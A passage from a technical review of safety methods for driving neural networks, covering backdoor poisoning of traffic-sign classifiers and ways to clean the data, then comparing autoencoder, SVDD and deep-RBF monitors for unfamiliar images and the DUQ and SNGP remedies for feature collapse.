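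In an RBF layer, the 80 km/h prototype has one coordinate for the note. If we ignore the push from the wrong classes, the loss is smallest when this coordinate equals the average of the feature over all images with that label. If a share ρ of those images have a note, the average is ρ, while for every other class it is 0. Now add a note to a 60 km/h sign. Its squared distance to the 60 km/h prototype grows by 1, and its squared distance to the 80 km/h prototype grows by

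(1 − ρ)² − ρ² = 1 − 2ρ.

The note therefore brings the sign closer to 80 km/h, relative to 60 km/h, by only 2ρ. This shift is 0.16 with 179 poisoned images and 0.82 with 1,434. The prototype can't move further towards the note without moving away from the genuine signs, so the trigger's strength depends on how many of the images with that label are poisoned.

Training can get around this by changing the feature extractor so that a note alters many features at once and moves the whole feature vector to the 80 km/h prototype. SoftML encourages this by moving every poisoned image towards the prototype of its false label, but the clean images counteract it. According to the benchmark's page, *gtsrb dataset*, the training set contains 30 photographs of each physical sign. Even with 1,434 images poisoned at random, only about one of a typical sign's 30 photographs has a note. The others look almost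 the same and keep the correct label, so the feature extractor has to separate them from the poisoned one by the note alone.

With enough poisoned images, the extractor learns to do so, and the distance layer offers no protection. The tanh may also add to the resistance by limiting how strongly any single feature can respond to the note. Testing a softmax ResNet20 with the same tanh would have shown how much of the resistance comes from the prototypes.

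### Ranking the training images by distance

If the network has not fully learned the backdoor, the poisoned images stay far from the prototype of their false label. Burruss and colleagues use this to clean the training set:

1. Train the RBF network on the whole set, poisoned images included.
2. For each training image, compute the distance to the prototype of its own label, whether or not the network predicts that label.
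3. Rank the images by this distance.
4. Flag every image whose distance exceeds a threshold β, which the group set to 1.72.

The method compares each image with its label, so it would also find accidental labeling mistakes. It doesn't use the reject output, which would miss many of the poisoned images because a 60 km/h sign with a note can be far from the 80 km/h prototype and still close to the 60 km/h one.

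The ranking's AUROC was 1.0 for every poisoned set of up to 1,075 images and fell to 0.89 at 1,434. At 1,075 images, the attack already succeeded about 30% of the time, so the ranking still worked after the backdoor had begun to take effect.

A simple calculation shows that the ranking has to fail once half the images in the class are poisoned. Suppose the genuine 80 km/h signs all have the same features and the poisoned images all share a different set, a distance D away. The prototype settles at the average, which is ρD from the genuine signs and (1 − ρ)D from the poisoned images. When ρ is 10%, the poisoned images are 81 times as far from the prototype as the genuine signs, in squared distance. At 41% they are only about twice as far, and at 50% the distances are equal. Above 50%, the genuine signs are farther away, so the ranking treats them as the poisoned ones. The ranking can fail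 earlier if the feature extractor learns to map the poisoned images onto the prototype, which may be why the AUROC dropped while they were still a minority.

Burruss's thesis says the cleaning method needs no verified clean data. This is true of ranking the images but not quite of setting the threshold β, which the group chose by looking at the distances of the poisoned images. An engineer who already knew which images were poisoned would not need the method. An engineer without that knowledge could more realistically inspect the most distant images of each class by eye until they no longer looked suspicious. With an AUROC close to 1, the poisoned images would come first.

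### Activation clustering

Burruss and colleagues compared their method with activation clustering, which Chen and colleagues introduced for the same purpose. Activation clustering also uses features and needs no trusted data, but it works with an ordinary softmax network. The engineer trains the network on the suspect data and records the last hidden layer's activations for each training image. The engineer then takes each class separately, reduces its activations to about ten dimensions, and divides them into two groups with k-means, a standard algorithm that puts each point in the group with the nearest centre.

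Activation clustering is based on the idea that the network recognises a genuine speed-limit sign by its own features but a poisoned one by the features of a stop sign and a sticker, so their activations differ even though the prediction is the same. On MNIST with 10% poisoned data, it separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy, against 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. On a set of American road signs, its accuracy was 100%.

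K-means splits every class into two groups, even a clean one, so a further test must decide whether either group is poisoned. The test that worked best in the experiments was to train a new network without the suspicious group and then use it to classify that group's images. The new network mostly assigns clean images their training label and poisoned images the class they came from. Chen and colleagues divide the number of images assigned their training label by the number assigned the most common other class, and treat a ratio below 1 as a sign of poisoning. The ratio was below 0.2 for every poisoned class they examined and above 3 for every clean one.

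Burruss and colleagues found that activation clustering caught fewer poisoned traffic-sign images than the RBF ranking and wrongly flagged more than 15,000 clean ones, compared with at most 5,000 for the RBF ranking.

This comparison was probably unfair to activation clustering. Burruss and colleagues describe the k-means step but no further test. When Chen and colleagues clustered clean classes, the smaller group held between 30% and 47% of the images. Flagging the smaller group in all 43 classes would therefore flag about 11,000 to 18,000 clean traffic signs, and 15,000 is well within that range. Burruss and colleagues also reduced the activations with principal component analysis and credited this choice to Chen and colleagues, who had found independent component analysis more effective.

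Activation clustering does seem open to one criticism, that when only a few images are poisoned, k-means may split the clean images in two and leave the poisoned ones scattered across both groups. Chen and colleagues did not test sets with less than 10% poison. They could not insert a working backdoor below 10% on their road signs, but the softmax ResNet20 was already vulnerable at 5%. The RBF ranking did well on such sparse poison, with an AUROC of 1.0 for 179 poisoned images.

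Its 5,000 false alarms are still a lot. Discarding those images would remove 13% of the training set, and even if the method caught all 1,434 poisoned images, more than three quarters of the flagged images would be clean. An AUROC of 1.0 means some threshold would have avoided nearly all of these errors. Either most of the false alarms occurred in the most heavily poisoned set, or the threshold of 1.72 was too low.

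### Triggers that distance may miss

Both cleaning methods depend on the trigger, here an easily visible yellow note, changing the image's features. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that clustering fails with subtler triggers, such as a single changed pixel in CIFAR-10 images, because the poisoned and clean images no longer have clearly different features. The RBF ranking would have the same problem if the features were the same, because the images would then be equally far from the prototype.

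The overview also covers clean-label attacks, in which the poisoned images keep their correct labels. Some use feature collision, where the attacker alters an image until its features match those of a chosen image from another class. Ranking images by their distance from the prototype of their label relies on a mismatch between image and label, and clean-label attacks avoid an obvious mismatch. Burruss and colleagues tested only poisoning that changed the labels.

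Cleaning the data can't fix a weakness that does not come from the data. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) examines triggers that work on unpoisoned networks. Activation clustering did not detect images with these triggers either. Its scores for sets with and without triggers overlapped, and many clean sets looked more suspicious than sets with triggers.

Repairing the network is an alternative to finding every poisoned image. The 2020 evaluation found that a short period of further training on clean data removed the backdoors, but this requires trusted images, which both cleaning methods are designed to avoid needing. Chen and colleagues instead corrected the poisoned digits' labels and continued training for 14 epochs, compared with 80 for training from scratch. This reduced the error rate from about a third to below 2% in every class.

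A more recent doctoral thesis by Paracha (2026) presents SecureLearn, which cleans the data and then trains the model on adversarial examples designed around its input features. It is meant to work against any poisoning attack and with models including decision trees, random forests and neural networks, whereas the RBF ranking requires a network with prototypes. Paracha reports that accuracy stayed above 90%. For backdoors, accuracy must be considered alongside the success rate on triggered inputs, since the softmax ResNet20 could classify ordinary signs correctly and still classify almost any sign with a yellow note as 80 km/h.

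## Autoencoder monitors for driving: detection and cost compared with the single network

Engineers clean the training set before the car drives, and once it is on the road they usually use a separate monitor to detect unfamiliar images. Burruss and colleagues built such a monitor for their model car from a variational autoencoder (VAE) and compared it with the deep-RBF network. Both detected almost the same number of black lines. The deep-RBF network used fewer computing resources, though the difference is probably smaller than the paper claims.

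### From reconstruction error to alarm

A VAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder compresses an image x into a short list of latent variables. For each variable, it outputs the mean and variance of a bell curve instead of a single value. The VAE draws a random value from each curve, and the decoder turns these values back into an image x̂. Training on familiar images reduces the difference between x and x̂. A second term in the loss keeps the bell curves close to a standard one, with mean 0 and variance 1.

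The VAE compresses each image into a few dozen or a few hundred latent variables, too few to store every pixel, so it relies on what its training images have in common, such as the usual shape and colour of the road. Its reconstruction tends to blur or omit objects that never appeared in training. The reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖², is then large, and the simplest monitor raises an alarm when this error exceeds a threshold.

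An autoencoder tends to reconstruct unfamiliar images poorly, but this is not guaranteed, because the training loss does not penalise a good copy of an unfamiliar image. SoftML similarly does not penalise an unfamiliar image whose features land near a prototype. The reconstruction error also weights every pixel equally, so a small dangerous object may raise it less than a harmless change in the light.

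### Combining evidence from successive images

*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) uses conformal prediction to set the alarm, calibrating it on familiar images that were not used to train the VAE. The p-value of a new image is the share of these calibration images whose reconstruction error is at least as large. If the alarm is set to trigger at p-values below 0.01, about 1% of familiar images will trigger it falsely, provided that they come from the same distribution as the calibration images. At 20 images a second, that is still about one false alarm every five seconds.

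Cai and Koutsoukos therefore combine N p-values into one number, called a martingale:

M = ∫₀¹ Π_k ε · p_k^(ε−1) dε.

M becomes large only if many of the p-values are small. Ten p-values of 0.5 give M ≈ 0.2. Lowering one of them to 0.01 raises M only to 0.4, while lowering all ten raises it to about 180 million.

In the VAE version, the N p-values come from N different random rebuilds of the same image. A running total then carries the evidence from one image to the next:

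S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + log M_(t−1) − δ).

The monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit τ. One setting in the experiments was N = 10, δ = 6 and τ = 156. If every p-value is 0.01, log M is about 19, so S grows by 13 with each image and passes the limit after 12 images, or 0.6 seconds. A single odd image adds at most 13 in this example, and S falls again afterwards.

The conformal guarantee does not apply to these alarms as directly as the paper suggests. Cai and Koutsoukos treat the ten p-values as independent, but ten reconstructions of one image have similar errors, so their p-values tend to be small together. Even a familiar image can raise S, because ten p-values of 0.05 give a log M of 7.7, which exceeds δ. The false alarm rate therefore depends mainly on δ and τ. Cai and Koutsoukos chose these with a simple search for settings that kept the average delay below 25 images, and they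 don't mention using a separate set of drives for the search.

The first test was of emergency braking in the CARLA simulator. One network estimates the distance to a stopped car from the camera image, and a separate controller brakes. The car starts about 100 metres away at 90 to 100 km/h. The distance network was trained on 8,160 images with light rain, up to 20 on CARLA's scale of 0 to 100. Its average error was about half a metre, but in one drive with heavier rain the error reached almost 11 metres and the car crashed.

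The rain stayed within the training range in 108 of the 200 test drives and exceeded it in the other 92. The VAE monitor detected all 92 and, depending on the settings, raised zero to two false alarms in the other 108. The average detection delay was 18 to 20 images, or just under a second, in which a car at full speed covers about 25 metres. Part of this delay is reasonable, since the rain increased gradually and an image at 21 on the scale looks much like one at 19.

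In one ordinary drive, the VAE reconstructed a speed-limit sign poorly, which lowered the p-values until the car had passed the sign. The running total prevented a false alarm. The same method would work with a deep-RBF network, because conformal prediction accepts any measure of how unusual an input is, including the network's reject output.

### A monitor with a single prototype

Cai and Koutsoukos also tested deep support vector data description (SVDD), a monitor with no decoder. Training moves the features of all familiar images as close as possible to one fixed centre c, and the score of a new image is the squared distance of its features from that centre, ‖φ(x) − c‖². SVDD is close to a deep-RBF network that has a single class and does no steering.

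SVDD can learn a useless solution in which every image gets the same features, a problem LeNet-5's designers also had to avoid. SVDD has only one class, so there are no wrong prototypes to push the features apart. Designers usually leave out bias terms and bounded activations such as tanh, because either would make it easy for the network to output the center c for every input.

SVDD performed about as well as the VAE on the braking task. It also missed none of the 92 drives with heavy rain, raised zero to two false alarms and had an average delay of 12 to 21 images. It was much faster than the VAE, taking 2.2 milliseconds per image on a desktop with one graphics card, compared with 37 for the VAE with ten rebuilds. The distance network it was monitoring took 3.9. With 20 rebuilds, the VAE took 75 milliseconds, longer than the 50 between images, yet the paper describes all these times as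 much shorter than that interval.

The second test used painted lines like those on the model car's track. CARLA's own end-to-end controller drove around a right-hand corner 105 times, each time with two black lines in a different position. Both monitors had trained on only 506 images without lines. The car crashed in 69 drives. The method detected the attack in all 105, including the 36 without a crash. Cai and Koutsoukos report no drives without lines for this corner, so the false alarm rate there is unknown.

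### Predicting crashes instead of unfamiliar images

An unfamiliar image is a problem only if the controller steers badly on it. In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019) scored their monitor, SelfOracle, on whether its alarms were followed by a crash or a departure from the road.

SelfOracle also uses an autoencoder. It averages the reconstruction error over the last few images so that one odd image does not trigger an alarm. To set the threshold, it fits a gamma distribution (a skewed bell curve for positive numbers) to the errors on familiar images. For a false alarm rate of 5% on familiar images, the threshold is the error value above which 5% of the fitted distribution lies.

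Stocco and colleagues tested it in a simulator made by the online school Udacity, with three steering networks, one of them DAVE-2, on three tracks. The networks had trained in daylight and good weather. The team then added darkness, rain, snow and fog, which grew and faded over 60 seconds, and ran 72 simulations. To count as a success, an alarm had to come within a window of about three seconds that ended more than four seconds before the crash or departure. These are the combined results for the VAE version:

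| Accepted false alarm rate | Crashes and departures predicted | Precision | False alarms, changed conditions | False alarms, familiar conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 405 of 526 (77%) | 28% | 11.9% | 4.6% |
| 1% | 294 of 526 (56%) | 32% | 5.2% | 0.2% |

The false alarm rates are percentages of three-second windows, so 4.6% is roughly one false alarm per minute in familiar conditions. The paper's introduction gives the 77% alongside a false alarm rate of 1%, but the two figures come from different thresholds.

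At the looser setting, almost three out of four alarms in changed conditions were not followed by a crash or departure in the relevant period. Many of these images were unfamiliar, which is what the monitor was trained to detect, but the steering networks could still drive through moderate rain. A car that stopped at every alarm would make about 2.5 unnecessary stops for each useful one.

The long warning time also needs caution. Detection hardly got worse when the alarm had to come six seconds before the crash, which surprised Stocco and colleagues. They suggest that the tracks are partly responsible, because the weather had already become unusual well before the car crashed. The monitor may therefore have detected only the weather, and nothing about the approaching crash.

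A plain autoencoder with one hidden layer predicted 72% at the 5% setting, with slightly fewer false alarms than the VAE. Like the SVDD result, this suggests that a separate monitor need not be large. DeepRoad, an older method that compares each image with stored training images, predicted only 33%.

The deep-RBF network's precision of 96.4% can't be compared with SelfOracle's 28%, because Burruss and colleagues counted every rejected line image as a correct alarm, whether or not the car would have left the track. They did not report how the network would have steered on those images, so we don't know how many of the rejections were necessary.

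### An autoencoder that also steers

*Variational Autoencoder for End-to-End Control of Autonomous Driving* (Amini, Schwarting and colleagues, 2018) makes the controller part of a VAE. The encoder has almost the same layers as DAVE-2 and compresses each image into 25 latent variables. One of these is trained to match the curvature of a human driver's path. The decoder uses all 25 to rebuild the image. The loss is a weighted sum of the steering error, the reconstruction error and a term that keeps the latent variables close to a standard normal distribution.

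This design keeps one network and, unlike a deep-RBF network, produces a continuous steering value. It needs a decoder, but the decoder doesn't have to delay the steering value, which is available as soon as the encoder finishes.

To detect novelty, Amini and colleagues draw 20 sets of latent values for each image and decode all of them. For each pixel, they compare the camera's value with the average of the 20 rebuilt values and divide the difference by their standard deviation. The average over all pixels is the novelty score:

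D = mean over pixels of |x − E[x̂]| / √Var[x̂].

Dividing by the standard deviation gives less weight to pixels where the rebuilt images differ from one another. In the Boston recordings, these pixels were mostly around nearby vehicles, the distant horizon and snow beside the road, because 25 variables are too few to capture such details. Without the division, an ordinary car in the next lane could raise the score a lot.

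The team recorded about four hours of driving with a full-size Toyota Prius and trained the network on daytime images. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the training scores, so it flags 5% of the training images. The network then flagged 97% of images taken at night and every image from a camera with a faulty white balance. These cases are much easier to detect than a line across the road because they change the whole image. If familiar images on the road have scores similar to the training images, a camera taking 30 images a second would produce 1.5 false alarms per second. A car would therefore need some rule for combining results from successive images, like the one that Cai and Koutsoukos use.

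Sharing the network made steering slightly worse. The steering loss on held-out images was about 4.4, compared with 3.8 for a network that only steered. The paper reports a 14% increase, but relative to the steering-only network it is 16%. These results come from recorded images, and the paper reports no drives in which the car acted on the novelty score.

The VAE also gives a variance for the steering variable itself. This variance was about 18 times as large on the images with the largest steering errors as on those with the smallest. It grew in sharp bends, which were rare in the training data and leave little of the road ahead in the camera's view. The VAE therefore gives separate warnings about the image and the steering, while a deep-RBF network has a single reject output for both.

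Burruss and colleagues acknowledge this design but object that the decoder takes a lot of computation and that someone has to choose the number of latent variables. Amini and colleagues did try five numbers before settling on 25. A deep-RBF network also has settings to choose, including the margin λ, the rejection threshold γ and the number of steering classes, although Burruss and colleagues say it has no extra ones to tune.

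### One more line and ten fewer false alarms

For their own comparison, Burruss and colleagues trained a VAE on the same 4,200 images and for the same 150 epochs as the deep-RBF network. Its encoder has five convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, and its decoder mirrors them. They cite Cai and Koutsoukos's monitor as its basis but describe no conformal test or running total, so they seem to have scored each image separately.

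Both detectors then examined the 1,028 recorded images, 120 of them with a line. The paper gives only percentages, but these fit just one set of whole numbers:

| Detector | Lines caught | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-RBF network | 109 of 120 | 4 of 908 | 90.83% | 96.4% |
| VAE monitor | 108 of 120 | 14 of 908 | 90% | 88.5% |

One detector found one more line image than the other. The uncertainty in each recall would be about five percentage points either way even if the 120 images were independent, so there is no evidence that either detector finds more lines.

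The gap in false alarms looks more substantial, but it could easily reverse if the experiment were repeated, because the comparison uses two trips around one track and one trained copy of each network. Fisher's exact test would give a p-value of about 0.03 if every image were independent, but the images are frames of a video at 30 frames a second. The ten extra false alarms amount to a third of a second, and a single shadow or reflection on the track could have caused all of them.

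The deep-RBF network also had the advantage of a threshold, γ, chosen on these same images. The paper does not explain how the VAE's threshold was set, and a slightly stricter or looser one would change the VAE's recall and precision. The paper also gives no AUROC for either detector, so the two can't be compared across thresholds. Setting both thresholds to give the same false alarm rate would have made the comparison fairer.

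The results support a more modest conclusion, that on this track and with this kind of line, the deep-RBF network detected anomalies about as well as a VAE used only for detection. The March version of the paper says it performed "slightly better", and the August version drops "slightly" without adding any new data.

The VAE was also never run while the car was driving. Running it alongside the softmax controller on the same 12 approaches would have shown whether a separate monitor stops the car more often than the deep-RBF network, which stopped it on seven of them.

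### How much the single network saves

If detection is about equal, the case for the deep-RBF network rests on its cost. Burruss and colleagues measured the average time per image and the memory use of three networks:

| Network | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Deep-RBF network, steering and detection | 44 ms | 1.1 GB |
| Original DAVE-II, steering only | 65.4 ms | 2.0 GB |
| VAE, detection only | 53 ms | 3.6 GB |

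The deep-RBF network runs in 44 milliseconds, a reported 62.8% reduction in execution time "compared to the VAE". That figure compares it with the combined time of the controller and the VAE monitor, 118.4 milliseconds, which assumes that the two run one after the other. Compared with the VAE alone, the reduction is only 17%.

The two networks don't have to run one after the other, because both use the same camera image and neither needs the other's result. If they run in parallel, the pair takes as long as the slower network, 65.4 milliseconds, and the deep-RBF network takes 33% less time. On a small computer, the true saving probably lies between this figure and the one for running them in sequence, since two networks on one processor slow each other down. Burruss and colleagues measured the times on a desktop with a 16-core processor and four graphics cards, not on the car's Raspberry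 Pi.

Only part of the remaining saving comes from combining two tasks. The deep-RBF network is 21 milliseconds faster than DAVE-II alone, even though it also detects unfamiliar inputs. Adding an RBF layer can't speed up a network. Burruss and colleagues attribute the saving to removing the fully connected layers, which left fewer operations after the convolutional layers. An engineer could remove those layers from an ordinary steering network too. If that network then also took 44 milliseconds, the deep-RBF network would deliver its steering command no sooner and would save only the monitor's computation.

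Even that explanation may be incomplete. In the similar encoder built by Amini and colleagues, the convolutional layers need about 27 million multiplications per image and the fully connected layers about 1.3 million. Removing the fully connected layers would save less than 5% of the arithmetic, which seems too little to explain a one-third reduction in time. The fully connected layers would account for a larger share if Burruss and colleagues used larger input images, but they do not report the input size.

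The absolute times are also strangely long. The distance network that Cai and Koutsoukos used for emergency braking has the same sequence of layers as DAVE-II, and it took 3.9 milliseconds on a desktop with one graphics card. Burruss and colleagues report 65.4 milliseconds on a machine with four. Larger images may account for part of the gap, but fixed software delays, such as loading an image or starting each calculation, probably account for much of it. If so, the measured times are weak evidence of how the designs would compare in a well-optimised car.

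The same doubt applies to the memory figures. DAVE-II's roughly 250,000 parameters take up only one megabyte of the 2.0 gigabytes in the table. Most of the rest is probably working memory that the deep-learning software reserves. Two networks in the same program could share some of it, so adding 2.0 and 3.6 gigabytes may overstate what the pair needs. If the figures are taken at face value, the deep-RBF network uses 80% less memory than the pair.

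A VAE is also slow for a monitor. In Cai and Koutsoukos's experiments, SVDD took about a seventeenth of the time of the VAE with ten rebuilds and detected rain at least as well. In *Design Methodology for Deep Out-of-Distribution Detectors in Real-Time Cyber-Physical Systems*, Yuhas, Ng and Easwaran (2022) instead made existing detectors faster. They used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies the best settings found so far, to simplify how the detector prepares each image, and they stored the network's numbers with fewer bits. They report a drastically shorter response time with comparable accuracy. A single network will usually be faster than a controller with a monitor, but the difference could be only a few milliseconds.

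### Whether a monitor should share the controller's features

A separate monitor keeps the steering continuous, and engineers can add or replace it without changing the controller, which is partly why Stocco and colleagues chose one. It may also catch mistakes that a shared network can't. If the convolutional layers give a black line the same features as a curb, the deep-RBF network steers wrongly and also fails to warn. A VAE has its own layers and compares pixels, so it can still reconstruct the line poorly and trigger a warning.

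However, the monitor is only partly independent of the controller. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) notes that SelfOracle is connected to the steering network only through their shared training set. Sharing this data lets the monitor treat the controller's training images as familiar, but it also exposes both networks to any gaps and errors in the data. For example, if an attacker poisons the recordings with yellow notes, the VAE will learn to reconstruct yellow notes. Both networks also depend on the same camera, and Cai and Koutsoukos suggest studying attacks that mislead both at once.

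The 2024 paper mainly criticizes SelfOracle for having no information about the steering network. A monitor that sees only the camera image can't distinguish the 69 drives in which painted lines caused a crash from the 36 in which they did not. The model car provides a little evidence that shared features help here, because the deep-RBF network steered acceptably on all 11 line images that it let through. This would be expected if lines that hardly change the features affect neither the steering nor the reject output. The VAE let 12 through, but the paper does not report how the controller steered on those.

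Two recent studies looked at this question in much larger driving models. Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, attached a small monitor to three models that plan a path using internal feature vectors for other road users, the car's own motion and the map. The monitor computes a linear score for each vector and combines the scores by taking the logarithm of the average of their exponentials, so one high score still raises the result when most scores are low. If 19 vectors score 0 and one scores 5, their ordinary average is 0.25, but the combined score is 2.1.

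Unlike a VAE or a deep-RBF network, this monitor learns from failures. The team let each model drive 220 simulated routes and recorded every collision, missed red light or stop sign, and departure from the route. They then trained the monitor to recognise the two seconds before such an event, leaving the driving model unchanged.

On 44 test routes with the model DriveTransformer, Liang and colleagues' monitor separated dangerous from ordinary moments with an AUROC of 0.833, compared with 0.715 for a simpler monitor that detects sudden changes in the planned path and the controls. Reading out the features added only 2.67% to the running time. With a threshold that gave false alarms on 5% of ordinary moments, the monitor caught 49.7% of the failures, about the same as the simpler monitor's 50.5%. Its warnings came about 1.4 seconds ahead on average for the failures it caught, or 0.70 seconds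 if missed failures count as zero. The team chose this threshold on the test routes themselves, and at the simulator's 20 steps a second, a 5% rate could still mean one false alarm per second.

Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, found that a monitor may not need shared features, although the earlier results seem to favour them. They tested monitors for VAD, one of the three models that Liang and colleagues used, on recorded drives. A monitor trained on VAD's internal planning features predicted path errors above two metres with an AUROC of 0.868. Another, trained only on the car's motion, the navigation command and the planned path, reached 0.924, and adding the internal features to it brought no statistically detectable improvement.

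Path error depends on the planned path, which may give the second monitor an unfair advantage. Advani and colleagues therefore repeated the test with outcomes that also depend on information that monitor doesn't receive, such as how close the car comes to other road users or the edge of the road. The internal features still added nothing measurable. The result was similar for a network that produces lane maps, where the internal features scored 0.780 and the finished map scored 0.825.

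The two studies' results may conflict less than they seem to. The competing monitors in the main comparison by Liang and colleagues calculate risk from planned paths and predicted traffic, and are not described as trained on recorded failures. Some of the 0.833 may therefore come from learning from failures rather than from access to the internal features. Advani and colleagues trained both kinds of monitor on the same errors, which isolates the value of the features better, but they used recorded drives, in which a bad plan can't cause a crash.

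The lane-map experiment also compared two monitors that used the same internal features. One was trained on known errors and reached an AUROC of 0.773. The other, a novelty monitor, measured only how unusual the features were and reached 0.729. The difference is small, considering that the novelty monitor needed errors only to set its threshold.

These studies suggest that the model car could use a lightweight external monitor that reads the steering command as well as the image, an option Burruss and colleagues did not test. The softmax controller responded to every line with a sharp left turn, which is suspicious in itself on a straight or before a right bend. A simple rule against sudden jumps in steering might have caught some of the eight departures from the track. Training a monitor on failures would take more work, because the group would first have to let the car leave the track often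 enough to provide training data.

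## DUQ and its successors: keeping unfamiliar inputs apart in feature space

A detector that works on a controller's features can only flag an unfamiliar image if the image's features are unusual too. Training doesn't ensure this, because a classifier only has to separate its classes and may discard everything else in the image, including whatever makes it unfamiliar. The features can then be close to a prototype, so the RBF layer accepts the image. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) called this feature collapse in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* and proposed DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification), a deep-RBF network with an extra training penalty meant to prevent it.

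### A strange input with ordinary features

The DUQ paper illustrates the problem with two measurements, x₁ and x₂. Both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Apart from a little noise, the class depends only on whether x₁ is positive, so the best possible classifier ignores x₂. Suppose the network then receives the input (1, 1000), which is very unlike anything in the training data.

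Suppose the feature extractor keeps only x₁, and the prototypes are at 0.8 and −0.8, roughly the average of x₁ in each class. The squared distance from (1, 1000) to the nearer prototype is 0.04, the same as for the ordinary input (1, 0), so no threshold can separate the two. If the extractor keeps both measurements, with prototypes at (0.8, 0) and (−0.8, 0), the squared distance is about a million, and any reasonable threshold rejects the input.

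The two extractors classify the training data equally well. The SoftML loss is lower for the one that discards x₂, because keeping x₂ adds an average of 1 to the squared distance between a training input and its own prototype.

Whether the network should reject (1, 1000) depends on what x₂ is. If x₂ is a medical measurement, a doctor would want to know that it is abnormal, but if it is the temperature on a distant planet, the classifier should ignore it. A steering network can ignore the colour of the sky but perhaps not water on the road, and steering labels alone don't distinguish the two. Forcing a network to keep more information can also make it less accurate, because it has to represent changes that are irrelevant to its task.

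### DUQ's distances and loss

DUQ's distance to class k is

d_k(x) = ‖A_kᵀ f(x) − e_k‖² / (2nσ²),

where e_k is the prototype, a list of n numbers, and σ is a constant called the length scale. This is the general deep-RBF distance with p = 2, divided by a constant. DUQ turns it into a similarity, K_k = exp(−d_k), which is 1 at the prototype and falls towards 0 far away. The network predicts the class with the highest similarity and uses that similarity as its certainty. In the image experiments σ was 0.1, so the similarity falls to 0.37 when the transformed features differ from the prototype by about 0.14 per coordinate.

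The loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and adds up the binary cross-entropy of the answers. For an image of class y this gives

L = −log K_y − Σ_(j≠y) log(1 − K_j) = d_y − Σ_(j≠y) log(1 − exp(−d_j)).

The first term, d_y, is the same as in SoftML, and so is its constant pull towards the correct prototype. The two losses differ in how they push an image away from the wrong prototypes. The push is the rate at which the loss falls as d_j grows, which is 1 / (exp(d_j) − 1) in DUQ and 1 / (1 + exp(d_j − λ)) in SoftML:

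| Distance to a wrong class | Push in DUQ | Push in SoftML with λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.12 |

DUQ has no margin. Its loss pushes an input's features away from a wrong prototype very strongly at short range and hardly at all beyond a distance of 2, and an engineer can change this range by changing σ. The gradient of the squared distance vanishes near a wrong prototype, which weakens SoftML, but DUQ's strong push at short range more than compensates for this.

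DUQ also learns its prototypes by a running average instead of gradient descent. At each training step, a prototype keeps 99% to 99.9% of its old value and takes the rest from the transformed features of its class in the current batch of images. With the rest of the network fixed, the prototype settles at the mean of those features across the class, which minimises the first term of the loss. Van Amersfoort and colleagues credit this procedure and the new loss with making RBF networks stable enough to train. On FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, DUQ without its penalty matched the softmax network's accuracy of 92.4%.

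### The gradient penalty

Neither loss has a term for images outside the training set, so either one can collapse features. DUQ therefore adds a penalty to the loss:

w · (‖∇_x Σ_k K_k‖² − 1)².

The gradient ∇_x measures how fast the sum of the similarities changes when the pixels change, and w sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty discourages gradients above 1, where the output changes too much in response to small changes in the input, and gradients near 0, where it barely changes. In a toy problem with two crescents of points, a one-sided penalty, applied only to large gradients, left the network certain about regions far from the data. With the two-sided penalty, it was certain only near the crescents.

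Mathematically, the penalty doesn't rule out feature collapse. In the example with two measurements, a network satisfies the penalty if its output changes at the required rate with x₁ and not at all with x₂, yet it still accepts (1, 1000). van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty has no effect in directions at right angles to the gradient, and they describe their explanation of why it works as speculative.

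In experiments, the penalty made little difference on one dataset and a large difference on another. With FashionMNIST as the familiar data and handwritten digits as the unfamiliar data, DUQ reached an AUROC of 0.948 without the penalty and 0.955 with a small one. A softmax network with the same feature extractor reached 0.843, so the distance layer and its loss account for almost all of DUQ's gain over it. Larger penalties reduced DUQ's AUROC to about 0.93.

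With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar data, the results were:

| Network | AUROC |
|---|---|
| DUQ without the penalty | 0.861 |
| Softmax | 0.906 |
| DUQ with the penalty | 0.927 |
| Five softmax networks, averaged | 0.933 |

Without the penalty, the distance layer did worse than ordinary softmax. This is a concern for the network on the model car, which had a distance layer and nothing to prevent feature collapse. DUQ's loss differs from SoftML, but both pull features towards the correct prototype in the same way, and van Amersfoort and colleagues suspect that this pull causes the collapse. Photographs in one class vary a lot, so training has to map very different images to one point. Images of a track from a fixed camera vary less, which may have helped the car's network.

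The penalty lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.2% to 93.2% and increased training time from 27 to 103 seconds per pass through the data. It adds no time after training, but DUQ still takes about 25% longer per image than a softmax network.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues chose w on CIFAR-10 more carefully than γ was chosen on the car. They picked the value at which DUQ's certainty best separated right from wrong predictions on validation images, without using any unfamiliar images. They point out that nobody has a representative collection of the difficult traffic situations a car has yet to meet.

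### SNGP limits how far each layer can squeeze

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, constrained the layers themselves. Their method, SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process), aims for a feature extractor that satisfies

L₁ · ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ · ‖x − x′‖

for any two inputs, with L₁ above zero. Mathematicians call such a function bi-Lipschitz. The lower bound prevents different inputs from getting the same features, and the upper bound prevents nearly identical inputs from getting very different ones.

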